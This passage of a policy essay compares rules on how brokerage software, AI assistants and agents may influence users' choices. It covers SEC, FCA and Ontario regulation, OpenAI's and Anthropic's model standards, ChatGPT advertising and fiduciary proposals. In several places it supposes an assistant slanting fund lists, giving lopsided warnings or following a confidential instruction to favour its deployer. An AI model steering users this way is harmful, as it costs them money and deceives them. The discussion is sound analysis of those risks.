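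The definition excluded technology that only informs people. The SEC's example was a web page that shows an investor's balance and past performance without predicting anything or guiding the investor towards an action. The definition also excluded a chatbot that only resets passwords. If the chatbot also discussed when to buy a particular security, it would have been covered, because the exclusion for clerical support applied only to interactions with no other purpose.

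An investor interaction meant engaging or communicating with an investor in nearly any way, including providing information, advertising and trading on the investor's behalf. The term applied whether the customer used the technology directly or a broker used it and then emailed the customer. It excluded back-office work such as settling trades.

The definition expressly included communications that regulators had long treated as falling short of a recommendation. The SEC's examples included research pages, electronic libraries of news and charts, and email alerts that customers sign up for and customise. NASD Regulation's 2001 notice had excluded such news alerts from the definition of a recommendation. The SEC wanted to include communications that are designed to guide investors towards an action, or that "have the effect" of doing so. The second half of that test would apply even if a firm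 had not meant to influence anyone.

### Influence was the scope, conflict was the wrong

The proposal did not forbid influence, and a firm that influenced its customers for their own benefit, or for no one's, had nothing to correct. The firm would have had to work through a sequence of steps for each use of a covered technology:

1. Evaluate the technology, including by testing it, and identify any conflict of interest. A conflict existed if the technology took the firm's own interest into account.
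2. Determine whether the conflict placed the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

Suppose a broker's software ranks funds partly by how much the broker earns from each. The broker could eliminate the conflict by deleting that factor, or keep the factor and neutralise its effect by adjusting the ranking until the broker's earnings no longer pushed any fund ahead of a better one. Telling customers about the factor would not have been enough. The SEC thought that an accurate disclosure would have to be long, technical and constantly changing, because the software keeps learning from customers' behaviour. A/B tests can make influence more powerful, but the SEC noted that firms can also use them to measure a conflict's effect, which would help firms remove it.

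In another example from the SEC, a firm's algorithm uses up-to-date prices for the firm's own products but old, higher prices for identical products from rivals. This makes the firm's products look cheaper than they should, which is a conflict under the proposed rules even if nobody planned it. If the error had favoured a rival's product, the rules would not have treated it as a conflict, although the investor might lose just as much. Other standards of conduct would still have applied.

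The proposal therefore centered on a duty of loyalty that applied much more widely than such duties usually do. Supporters of the "any influence" trigger can cite that scope in their favor, but the proposal's idea of wrongdoing fits the view that duties should begin with a conflict.

The SEC also cited a real case to show that conflicts of interest can be built into software. In 2022 it settled with Charles Schwab over automated portfolios that the firm marketed as having no advisory fee. The SEC alleged that the portfolios were pre-set to hold a certain share of cash because that level guaranteed revenue for an affiliate, and that the extra cash could hurt returns in a rising market. The case supports the concern about defaults, but it is weaker support for a new rule because Schwab was acting as an investment adviser and already owed its clients duties. The SEC could act because the firm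 allegedly hadn't disclosed the conflict. Under the 2023 proposal, a firm in that position would have had to do more than disclose it.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics complained that the proposal's definitions covered almost everything, even spreadsheets, and they were right. The SEC itself said that a spreadsheet would count if it used past correlations between business cycles and market returns to work out which mix of assets to recommend. A retirement calculator would presumably have counted too, because it forecasts an investment outcome. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens".

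The SEC answered that simple tools would need only simple checks. For a basic spreadsheet, a firm might just confirm that the formulas don't favour options that earn it more money. This is a fair answer about the checking, but the proposal also asked for paperwork. A firm would have had to describe in writing the material features of any covered technology it used with investors, along with any associated conflicts, and review those descriptions every year. That is a lot of effort to establish that nothing is wrong with a calculator that has no link to the firm's revenue.

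Critics also said the proposal duplicated duties that advisers and brokers already have. The SEC replied that the new rules would supplement these duties, and that software needs extra steps because of its complexity and reach. The objection is stronger for advisers, whose duty of loyalty covers the entire relationship, than for brokers, whose self-directed customers get no protection from the recommendation rules. The SEC seems to have recognized this, since it considered an alternative that would have covered only brokers' interactions that involve no recommendation. That alternative would have protected self-directed customers with much less duplication.

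Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, shared many of these concerns. Peirce also objected that the SEC was giving up on disclosure and on the idea that informed investors can decide for themselves. Robinhood had similarly told the SEC in 2021 that investors can navigate conflicts that firms adequately disclose. That may be true of a fixed commission, which a broker can state in a sentence. It is less plausible for a ranking that changes with each user, because even the firm may struggle to say how the conflict affected a particular list.

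The SEC acknowledged the hardest problem for AI assistants, which was that a firm can't easily identify every conflict in a model's output if it can't tell what the output is based on. The SEC said that such a firm probably could not meet the requirements, even if it licensed the model from another company. It mentioned large language models trained on data from the entire internet as a difficult case. It suggested adding features that explain a model's output, or limiting who can use the model and for what.

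Read strictly, a requirement to know everything that went into a model might have kept language models out of brokerage apps altogether, including those that would have helped customers. A requirement to test how a model affects customers' choices would be easier to meet and would address the harm more directly.

As a compromise, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed narrowing the rule to focus on the particular risks of predictive analytics and AI. A narrower rule could leave out spreadsheets and retirement calculators while still covering the assistant in a brokerage app. The committee's job is to speak for investors, so its doubts about the rule's scope are harder to dismiss than the industry's.

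### The withdrawal in June 2025

The SEC withdrew the proposed rules in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, a notice dated 12 June 2025, and said that any future action would begin with a new proposal. The law firm Proskauer reports in *SEC withdraws fourteen rule proposals* that the agency dropped all fourteen together, and that most observers had already doubted that the current commissioners would adopt them.

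The withdrawal leaves the United States without a federal rule requiring brokers to remove conflicts of interest from software that guides customers without recommending anything. The idea passed its first vote among the commissioners by a single vote and was dropped after a change of administration, which shows how little political support it had.

The SEC's withdrawal of the proposal is weak evidence about whether the idea was sound. The SEC did not announce that the conflicts were harmless or that existing law dealt with them. The same notice withdrew proposals on unrelated subjects, so it is hard to read as a judgment on this one. No firm ever had to comply, so there is no record of what compliance would have cost or whether customers would have chosen better funds. Opponents can fairly say that the SEC failed to find a workable definition in two years, but the withdrawal is not evidence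 that none exists.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

The UK's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", whether or not there is a recommendation or a conflict of interest. Firms must act in good faith, and under the FCA's handbook they fail to do so if they exploit customers' emotions or behavioural biases to mislead them or create demand for a product. Defaults and timing often work through such biases, so the Duty covers much of choice architecture.

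The Duty is less sweeping than "good outcomes" suggests. A firm has to act reasonably to bring those outcomes about but doesn't have to guarantee them, and customers still bear the ordinary risks of investments they understood and chose. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the FCA can take action.

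The FCA began to explain what this means for trading apps in June 2024, after its own experiment found that some app features can increase trading and risk-taking. It said firms must design and test their apps so that customers can make "effective, timely and properly informed investment decisions". On this reading, a firm has to look for the effects of its design before customers complain.

In April 2025 the FCA published a review of several trading apps. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm review of trading apps* (2025) reports that the firms did not use many engagement features, and that the FCA identified none that a firm was running in a way likely to cause harm. The FCA also praised a small number of firms for giving customers data about their own trading patterns. Its *Trading apps high level observations* says that it released a research paper on engagement features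 and trading outcomes alongside the review, "with the Consumer Duty in mind". The FCA urged firms to consider the research when designing their apps, although it acknowledged that the research did not directly link the features to financial losses.

The FCA took a sharper tone in December 2025. According to the trade site BrokersView's *FCA Issues Warning on Trading Apps Pushing CFDs and Crypto*, the FCA warned in a discussion paper that apps could breach the Duty by encouraging people to invest in high-risk products, including cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference (bets on price movements). The features that concerned it included game-like elements, push notifications and preset levels of investment or leverage (borrowing to increase the size of a bet). A preset amount is a default, so the FCA has now connected the Duty to one of the most ordinary forms of influence short of advice.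 But the warning was about risky products, and the FCA might not object to a preset amount for a cheap index fund.

For app design, the FCA has so far relied mostly on reviews, research and warnings, though it does enforce the Consumer Duty in general. In July 2026 it was investigating 11 potential breaches across the whole Duty, not just those involving apps (Investment Week, *'Gloves are off' as FCA investigates 11 potential breaches of Consumer Duty*, 2026).

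The British experience is evidence that a broad duty need not lead to a ban on ordinary design. The regulator had power over nearly every feature of these apps, and when it reviewed them it objected to few. The experience is weaker evidence that the Duty protects people. Perhaps the firms used few engagement features because of the Duty, but they may have had little interest in them anyway. A standard as open as "good outcomes" also gives firms less notice of what is required than a rule about recommendations does, and supporters of an advice-only rule would object to it on that ground.

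### AI and the edge of the Consumer Duty

The FCA intends to use the same Consumer Duty for AI. In January 2026 it launched a review, led by executive director Sheldon Mills, of how AI could affect retail finance. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* anticipates systems that recommend actions, start transactions and carry out decisions within limits the customer has agreed to. When the report came out in July, the FCA said its reliance on the Duty and on its rules for senior managers' responsibility was "critical" to keeping pace with the technology.

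The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says the Duty will stay as it is, though the firm expects the FCA to clarify how the Duty applies to autonomous AI. The FCA also planned to publish examples of good and poor practice, and to review within three to six months which activities need its authorisation.

The Consumer Duty binds firms that the FCA regulates. A broker that puts an assistant in its app is responsible for the assistant's effect on customers, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a regulated firm, even if people ask the chatbot where to put their savings. In *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, Grice (2026) reported in October that the FCA was calling on AI providers to do more to protect consumers. Regulators make such appeals to companies they have little power to compel. A duty that covers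 every kind of influence can still miss much of the influence people encounter, because it binds only some of the companies responsible.

### Ontario's compliance review

Ontario's securities regulator has tried to address the same practices without a new duty. On 22 October 2025, the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) published Staff Notice 33-760, which reports on a compliance review of online platforms. Staff checked the practices against existing obligations, according to the OSC's press release, carried in Mondo Visione's *Ontario Securities Commission Releases Findings On Digital Engagement Practices In Online Investing* (2025). Investment Executive's *OSC flags concerns with firms' digital tactics* identifies the firms involved as robo-advisers, online dealers and crypto platforms.

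The law firm BLG's *OSC Report On Digital Engagement Practices* (2026) describes a notice from OSC staff. The notice defines digital engagement practices to include features that engage investors "intentionally or unintentionally", so it covers them regardless of intent. Staff approved of tools that track savings goals and of prompts that encourage long-term investing or better account security. They objected to promotional or unsubstantiated language in push notifications, and to contests and rewards that led clients to trade more often, exposing them to risks and fees on trades they would not otherwise have made. Some firms had also hidden or left out information about charges.

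Ontario's regulator, like the UK's, was concerned with how the influence affected people. Its staff approved of prompts to save but criticised prompts to trade, although both can use the same technique.

The staff fitted the bad cases into two existing categories. A feature might amount to advice if it was linked to a specific product or used to influence an investment decision, and it might involve a conflict of interest if the firm gained from more trading. The first category is a stretch because, as CIRO decided less than five months later, influence alone does not make a message a recommendation. A dealer in Ontario might reasonably wonder which approach applies to its next notification. The second category avoids this difficulty because a conflict rule can cover a contest whether or not the contest counts as advice.

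The remedies in the notice are mostly procedural. According to BLG, firms should assess a feature at the design stage, monitor it after launch, and ask whether it gives advice. If it does, they must check that the advice suits the client. Clients should be able to control their notifications easily and should see all transaction charges before and after each trade. These steps cost much less than the SEC's requirement to find and neutralise every conflict that puts the firm first, but they give less assurance that a conflict has stopped affecting customers.

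### The savings example under a rule for all influence

If any influence triggers a duty, the duty covers every feature of the brokerage assistant's conversation. It also covers every feature of the variant in which an outside company's fund comes first by accident, and of a version that lists the cheapest funds first and warns about all of them equally. Since all three trigger the duty, what the firm has to do in each case depends on the test that comes after the trigger.

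Under the SEC's proposal, the assistant would have been a covered technology used in an investor interaction, so the firm would have had to look for conflicts of interest. Because the firm earns more from its own funds, it would have had to find out whether that interest affects the order of the list and where the caveats appear. If so, it might sort the funds by cost and attach the same warnings to all of them. The message about the price rise and the closing question would raise the same issue if the firm had tuned them to increase trading. The $10,000 in the order form is a less clear case. The code might copy a figure the user typed, without considering the firm's revenue. But the firm earns more when people trade, and if tests had shown that a pre-filled amount leads to more trades, it would be hard to argue that the firm's interest played no part.

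In the variant, the broker earns the same whichever fund the user picks, so the accidental ordering doesn't put the broker's interest ahead of the user's. The broker would therefore have had nothing to eliminate or neutralise, and the user who pays $80 instead of $10 would have had to rely on some other rule.

The Consumer Duty could apply to both versions. A British broker ought to foresee that many customers will pick the first fund on a list, and that this fund may be an expensive one if nobody has checked the order. It would have good reason to test the list and fix it if customers kept paying 0.8% for something they could get for 0.1%. It would also have to consider people who invest all their savings because the form suggested it. The Duty would not make the broker responsible for every poor choice, and a customer who read the fees and still preferred the first fund would have little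 to complain about.

Suppose the same user asks the question of a general-purpose chatbot that isn't part of any brokerage app. The answer could list the same expensive fund first and lead to the same $80 fee, but the SEC's proposal would not have applied, because it covered only brokers and investment advisers. The Consumer Duty would not apply either unless the chatbot's developer needed the FCA's authorisation. For that user, the most relevant standard may be the one the developer has written for its own model.

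## What AI developers ask of their own assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should treat people, and those rules go well beyond advice.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own, either directly or indirectly" (OpenAI, 2025). It counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, and a model can do all of these without recommending anything. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, later updates to the Spec mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and models' limits.

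The words "of its own" leave out a brokerage assistant that favours the broker's funds, because that assistant is pursuing the broker's agenda. Another rule forbids models to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other providers of language models, but OpenAI doesn't extend it to the revenue of a business that builds an app on its models. In OpenAI's example, a ChatGPT user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should reply that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI says the model should be cautious because of the potential conflict of interest.

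OpenAI lets those businesses steer their customers. In another example, a shop tells the assistant not to mention other stores and to redirect any question about them to the shop's own products, and the model should comply. OpenAI says it gives businesses broad latitude because those that restrict users too much will be less competitive. That is plausible for restrictions people notice, such as a refusal to discuss a rival's product. Competition does much less to prevent a slanted list, because customers who don't notice the slant have no reason to leave.

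OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override the rule on revenue. A business can override the defaults on objectivity, honesty and flattery with an explicit instruction. By default, a model should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and should not change its position just to agree with the user. OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception, so a business that overrides the honesty default may still break its agreement with OpenAI.

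The Spec's guidance on dependence is mostly about emotional ties. A model may not engage in a relationship that undermines someone's capacity or desire for human company. OpenAI also wants models to help people make their own decisions, but it has no specific rule for a saver who gradually comes to rely on the assistant for every financial decision.

The Spec also tells models to give information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving definitive advice. When a user asks "should I buy Acme stock?", the approved answer declines to give direct financial advice, then mentions that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual stocks. That is a sensible thing to tell a novice investor, but it comes close to recommending index funds and is probably the most influential sentence in the reply. A model can follow a rule against giving advice and still have a large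 effect on what people buy.

### Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It counts creating a false impression as deception, even through technically true statements or selective framing. Its rough test is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The test works well on the savings example, because few brokers would want their assistant to add "I listed these funds first because we earn more from them."

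Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code and has no wish to learn programming. Claude must therefore judge what someone would endorse, which is difficult in a short conversation with a stranger.

Anthropic differs most clearly from OpenAI in how it limits the businesses that deploy its model. They may restrict Claude, for instance to their own products, but may not use it against the people it is talking to. Claude must not manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency, whatever the business instructs. OpenAI's red-line principles also rule out using its models for manipulation at scale, but its honesty rule is a default that a business can override. As written, Anthropic's rules give a business's customers more protection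 from that business. Anthropic notes, however, that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app mostly listed harmful outputs to avoid, such as instructions for self-harm. They included much less about how an assistant may influence an ordinary choice.

### Features outside the model

OpenAI's Model Spec covers the model but not the app around it, so it doesn't apply to pre-filled forms or notifications. OpenAI also treats memory, custom instructions and monitoring as outside the model.

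Some features of a response, such as the closing question, come partly from the model and partly from the product. Several of the Spec's approved answers, including the one about Acme stock, end with an offer of more help. But on 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to one of its models, GPT-5.3 Instant, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In the same month, users complained about clickbait endings in ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted less of this phrasing, but its announcement doesn't explain how the phrasing got there.

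OpenAI says it will never use system messages, which are hidden instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles in ChatGPT and its other first-party products. A hidden instruction to keep people chatting might not break that promise, because an objective answer can still end on a cliffhanger. The instruction would then be ruled out only by the separate commitment not to optimise for time on the site that does users no good.

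Defaults become more important when an assistant can spend money. OpenAI's *Release notes* from late 2026 describe a Wallet where users can store a card for an agent's purchases. The Spec requires agents to stay within limits the user has agreed to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London without mentioning a budget, and the approved reply proposes a limit of $4,000 and asks whether that sounds right. Many people would presumably accept this default without much thought, but the example doesn't explain how the model should choose the number.

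### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, its low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and gave the number of countries as 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, and reports only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

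In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published before the test began, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would always be labelled and separate from them. It also promised not to sell users' data to advertisers or show them users' conversations, and said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It planned to keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics. It didn't mention finance, so it is unclear whether a fund company could advertise beneath an answer about someone's savings.

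ChatGPT's ads draw on much of the information it has about a person. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. Users can turn personalisation off, and those on the free plan can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages a day. When the test began, OpenAI said it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that by October the system used a custom language model to interpret what a user wanted across several turns of conversation, and ran auctions for the placements. That month OpenAI also introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, OpenAI, 2026).

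Even if OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, its ads can still influence choices. OpenAI notes that people often use ChatGPT while comparing options or working toward a decision, and presents this as a good moment for ads. A label helps because readers know that someone paid for the placement and can discount it. But a system that follows a whole conversation can time an ad for when the person is close to buying, and the label doesn't reveal that.

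In March 2026, OpenAI reported that people rarely dismissed the ads and that they had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is some evidence that users don't mind the ads, but not that the answers are independent of them, since people who can't detect a slant would keep trusting a slanted answer.

Google has shown ads alongside AI answers in its search results since 2024. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads because conversations with AI should be a "place to think", according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing this policy and promised to explain why if it did. A company without ads still has a commercial interest in its users' habits, since people who rely on an assistant every day are more likely to keep paying for it.

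### Detecting a breach

A user can't enforce the Model Spec or the constitution the way a client can enforce an adviser's duty. The developer decides whether its model has fallen short and what to do about it. An outsider would first have to find the breach, which is hard for several reasons.

OpenAI's models often fail to follow its Model Spec. In the company's published tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. With failures that common, one slanted answer proves very little, because it could easily be one of them.

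Hidden instructions are another obstacle. OpenAI tells its models to keep the text of system prompts private by default. It also tells them not to quietly follow an instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless a business has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential. A broker could therefore tell the assistant to put the broker's own funds first and mark that instruction as confidential. A customer who asked about the order might then get no useful reply.

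The promise about ads is easier to check. A researcher could ask the same questions many times from free accounts with ads and free accounts without them, then compare the products that ChatGPT mentions. If it consistently favoured advertisers' products more in the accounts with ads, that would be strong evidence of a breach. But if the company had trained a single model for both groups to favour products that advertisers like, both would get the same biased answers and the test would not detect the bias. Only someone with access to the training process could rule that out.

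### Broken promises as deception

A regulator might be able to enforce a promise that users can't enforce themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. In 2014 it settled with Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear even though recipients had several easy ways to save them.

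OpenAI's claim that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" fits this test. It is specific and about the present, and people may rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer about what to buy. If it were false, OpenAI would have trouble dismissing it as an aspiration.

The Model Spec would be harder to use against OpenAI, because the company admits that its models don't fully meet it. That admission would protect OpenAI if a model flattered someone by accident, but it would help much less if the company had deliberately trained the model to raise revenue, since OpenAI has said it intends not to do that.

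EU law on unfair commercial practices similarly distinguishes firm commitments from aspirations. If a company breaks a code of conduct that it has said it is bound by, that can count as misleading consumers, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the breach is likely to affect what consumers decide to buy. It is uncertain whether a document that one company writes about its own model would qualify as a code of conduct.

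Even a successful case might not help the person who chose the expensive fund. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. Many US states have consumer laws that allow private suits, but consumers would usually have to show that the broken promise caused their loss. This kind of enforcement also exposes companies that make precise promises to more legal risk than companies that make vague ones or none.

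### Should the standards be flexible?

Developers have good reasons not to ban all steering. One of OpenAI's examples is a maths tutor that gives hints but withholds the solution, even when the student demands it. The school wants the tutor to steer the student this way. A recipe app can reasonably decline to discuss sport, and nobody expects a shop's assistant to advertise competitors. A model also rarely has full information about a user's situation, so OpenAI prefers a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that people can change.

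Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* favours more flexibility, arguing that a model needs broad principles to cope with situations nobody foresaw and may apply specific rules badly when they don't fit. Anthropic accepts that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps a few absolute ones for especially high-stakes cases.

Critics worry more about the developer's freedom to rewrite the document than about the flexibility of any single rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like Anthropic to commit at least to consulting a named employee and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and to say so publicly if it overrules either. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a complete public spec is worth little unless the company commits to keeping it complete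 and public. Otherwise the company could switch to a different, secret spec without breaking its word. OpenAI would presumably reply that it has to revise the Spec as it learns, and that publishing each version lets people see what changed.

Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of influence. Tone, the length of a reply and the number of follow-up questions depend so much on context that a fixed rule for them would often be wrong. But a developer knows whether anyone has paid it for a placement, and it can promise, without relying on a model's judgement, that payment won't affect the order of a list. Anthropic's argument for bright lines applies quite well to such a promise, since users need it to be predictable and testable.

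### The savings example under the developers' standards

Suppose the broker builds its assistant on an OpenAI model and instructs it to list the broker's own funds first. Judging by the example of the shop, the Spec allows this. It is less clear whether the Spec allows the lopsided caveats. If the model left out caveats on its own, it would break the default against withholding important information. An explicit instruction from the broker could override that default, but the broker might then be violating OpenAI's usage policies.

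The broker could still ask Claude to focus on the broker's own funds. Warning customers only about rivals' fees would be much harder to justify, because it uses true statements to create a false impression, and the broker can't authorise that against its customers' interests. Whether Claude would actually refuse depends on its training and can't be determined from the constitution.

Neither document covers the $10,000 in the order form or the message about the price rise, if ordinary app code produces them. Both would probably allow the closing question, "Would you like to see how these did last year?", which looks like an ordinary offer. It would be a problem if someone had tuned the model to ask such questions to keep people in the app.

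In the variant, the model lists an outside company's fund first by accident, without an agenda or instructions to favour anyone. OpenAI's default of objectivity and Anthropic's concern for users' real interests still count against listing an expensive fund above an equivalent cheap one. But each developer would treat the ordering as a flaw to fix in a later model, and the user who had already paid $80 instead of $10 would get nothing back.

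A user who takes the same question to the free version of ChatGPT avoids the broker's instructions. ChatGPT might list the cheap fund first and give the same warnings for every fund. If OpenAI accepts ads for investments, a labelled ad for the 0.8% fund could appear directly below the answer, just as the user is about to choose. Someone who clicked on the ad and bought that fund would pay the same $80, even though OpenAI had kept its promise about the answer.

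## Duties triggered by trust, delegation or a conflict of interest

Users can't enforce the standards that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write for themselves. Some legal scholars would prefer duties that come from the relationship between a company and its users. They think these duties should depend less on whether a message endorses a choice than on whether the user trusted the company, handed it a task, or dealt with it while it stood to gain from the user's decision.

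### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is a person or organisation that the law requires to act in someone else's interest, such as a lawyer, a doctor or a trustee. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) applied the idea to online companies. A doctor may not use what a patient reveals against that patient, even if no contract forbids it. Balkin argued that people also have to trust companies like Google and Facebook with sensitive information, so the law could give these companies a similar duty. The duty need not be as strict as a doctor's, and its content would depend on the service and the trust and dependence it creates. The company's size would not determine it.

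Balkin also thought the idea would help with free speech law. The First Amendment may protect a stranger who reveals someone's secrets, but it generally doesn't protect a doctor who reveals a patient's. Justice White's concurrence in *Lowe* rested on a similar distinction between serving a client and addressing the public.

Daniel Solove, a law professor who writes on the site TeachPrivacy, had already argued for fiduciary duties over personal data in a 2004 book, and he credits Ian Kerr with the idea in 2001. Balkin restated the theory in a 2020 paper. Its abstract, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020) reproduced under the title *Fiduciaries*, lists duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty that would also bind anyone who later receives the data.

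These duties mainly concern what a company does with people's information, so a broker that lists expensive funds first for everyone, without using personal data, might not breach them.

### Loyalty in design

Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, brought the idea much closer to choice architecture. The duty they propose would forbid companies to design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. They point out that app users can only click on the buttons and menus the company gives them, which leaves them open to manipulation.

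The duty would arise when a company invites people's trust, they make themselves vulnerable by exposing themselves to the company, the company controls their online experience and how their data is processed, and they do trust it. A brokerage app that asks customers to open an account, link their bank and describe their savings goals would probably meet all four conditions.

Loyalty can mean different things in existing law. A lawyer must ultimately follow a client's wishes, even unwise ones, while a trustee can refuse to let a teenager spend the trust's money on sports cars. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's version because most people online are relatively unsophisticated and have little power over the platforms. This version would help a saver who never thinks to ask about fees, but it requires a company, and perhaps later a court, to decide what is good for someone. The duty covers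 only what the person has entrusted to the company, so a broker would have to look after a customer's investments but not their diet.

Customers could not sign the duty away in the terms of service. Lawmakers could also treat certain practices as disloyal unless the company proves them fair. A broker that ranked its own funds first would then have to justify the ranking. This would help customers considerably, because they can't see how the software produced it.

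In written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Hartzog (2023) recommended the same approach for companies that build large language models.

### Users and shareholders

Khan and Pozen, the best-known critics of the idea, take Facebook as their main example in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They argue that its directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. Facebook makes its money from advertisers, so it has little reason to put users first unless it gives up that business model.

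Khan and Pozen also doubted the comparison with doctors. In a summary of their article, they wrote that a doctor needs sensitive information to give individual judgments, whereas Facebook could provide a communications network without tracking people across the internet. Khan and Pozen saw Facebook's business model and market dominance as the larger problem, and they feared that lawmakers who adopted the fiduciary idea would neglect it.

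Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that the conflict between duties is illusory. Delaware's corporate law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. Directors who intentionally make a company break a legal obligation can be personally liable, even if the breach was profitable. If Congress gave Facebook a duty to its users, its directors would have to respect that duty as they do other laws that cost the company money. Richards and Hartzog compare such a duty to the minimum wage, and would also give users priority over shareholders wherever the two conflict.

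Tuch's reply seems right about the law, but it doesn't remove the commercial incentive. A company that loses money by being loyal will look for the cheapest way to comply, and a slanted ranking is hard for outsiders to detect. Tuch is right that strong self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, not a reason against them, but such duties need someone who can check whether companies comply.

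The comparison with doctors is stronger for AI assistants than it was for Facebook. An assistant answers one person's question, often after learning about their health or debts, and it needs those details to answer well. Some people also pay for their assistants, but payment doesn't guarantee loyalty. Customers pay brokers too, and a broker may still earn more when its customers make poor choices.

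### The Stanford proposal for AI agents

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published the brief *Designing Loyalty* on 25 August 2026. In it, Genasci Smith and colleagues distinguish a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next prompt, from an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for a user. One of their examples is Alexa for Shopping, an Amazon agent that uses a person's shopping history to recommend and buy products. They note that Amazon has an incentive to steer people toward its advertising partners and that users don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, but they don't show that the agent steers anyone.

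The brief proposes four obligations for the companies behind an agent:

- Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Prevent the agent from steering users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. A travel agent would breach this obligation if it booked a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.
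- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else. A company could breach this obligation without causing any harm, as a lawyer does by trading stocks on a client's information.
- Obtain the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas such as financial services.

The duty would fall on both developers and deployers, since the software can't own anything or answer to a court. According to the brief, courts probably wouldn't impose it on these companies under existing agency law, which governs people who act for others. Agency law requires the person giving the instructions to control the agent's actions directly. Users don't have that control over an AI company, so Congress would have to create the duty.

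A developer may not know about a deployer's referral fees, so holding both responsible for the same hidden payment would be harsh. The brief's second obligation covers agents under a company's "control", which suggests that each company would be responsible for what it can change.

In the brief, disclosure is one of the obligations but not a complete solution. Disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. An AI agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected, and may have let it act without asking first. A notice that the company "may earn a commission" doesn't reveal that a cheaper hotel was available. Labels on sponsored options also seem to have little effect in experiments with AI assistants.

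Private lawsuits would not be enough either, because users rarely notice steering and each loses little. The brief therefore recommends that companies report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage.

### A chatbot that only talks

The Stanford proposal covers an agent only while it is using authority a user has delegated to it, and only for that task. The brief takes this limit from ERISA, a 1974 law on employee benefit plans that makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Under a similar law, Amazon would owe a customer loyalty when its agent buys their groceries, but not in everything else it does for them. The brief would start with healthcare and finance, where companies already manage duties to patients or clients alongside duties to shareholders.

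This limit excludes chatbots that only talk. Under the proposal, a deployer owes the user loyalty if its agent books the affiliated hotel, but owes nothing if its chatbot lists the same hotel first and the user books it, even though the room and price are the same.

One reason to draw the line here is that a chatbot's user makes the final decision and can check another site first, while an agent may spend the money before its user knows. A narrow duty is also easier to pass into law. But the brief's argument against disclosure also applies to a chatbot that only gives advice, because someone reading its list can't see which hotels it left out or how it chose the rest.

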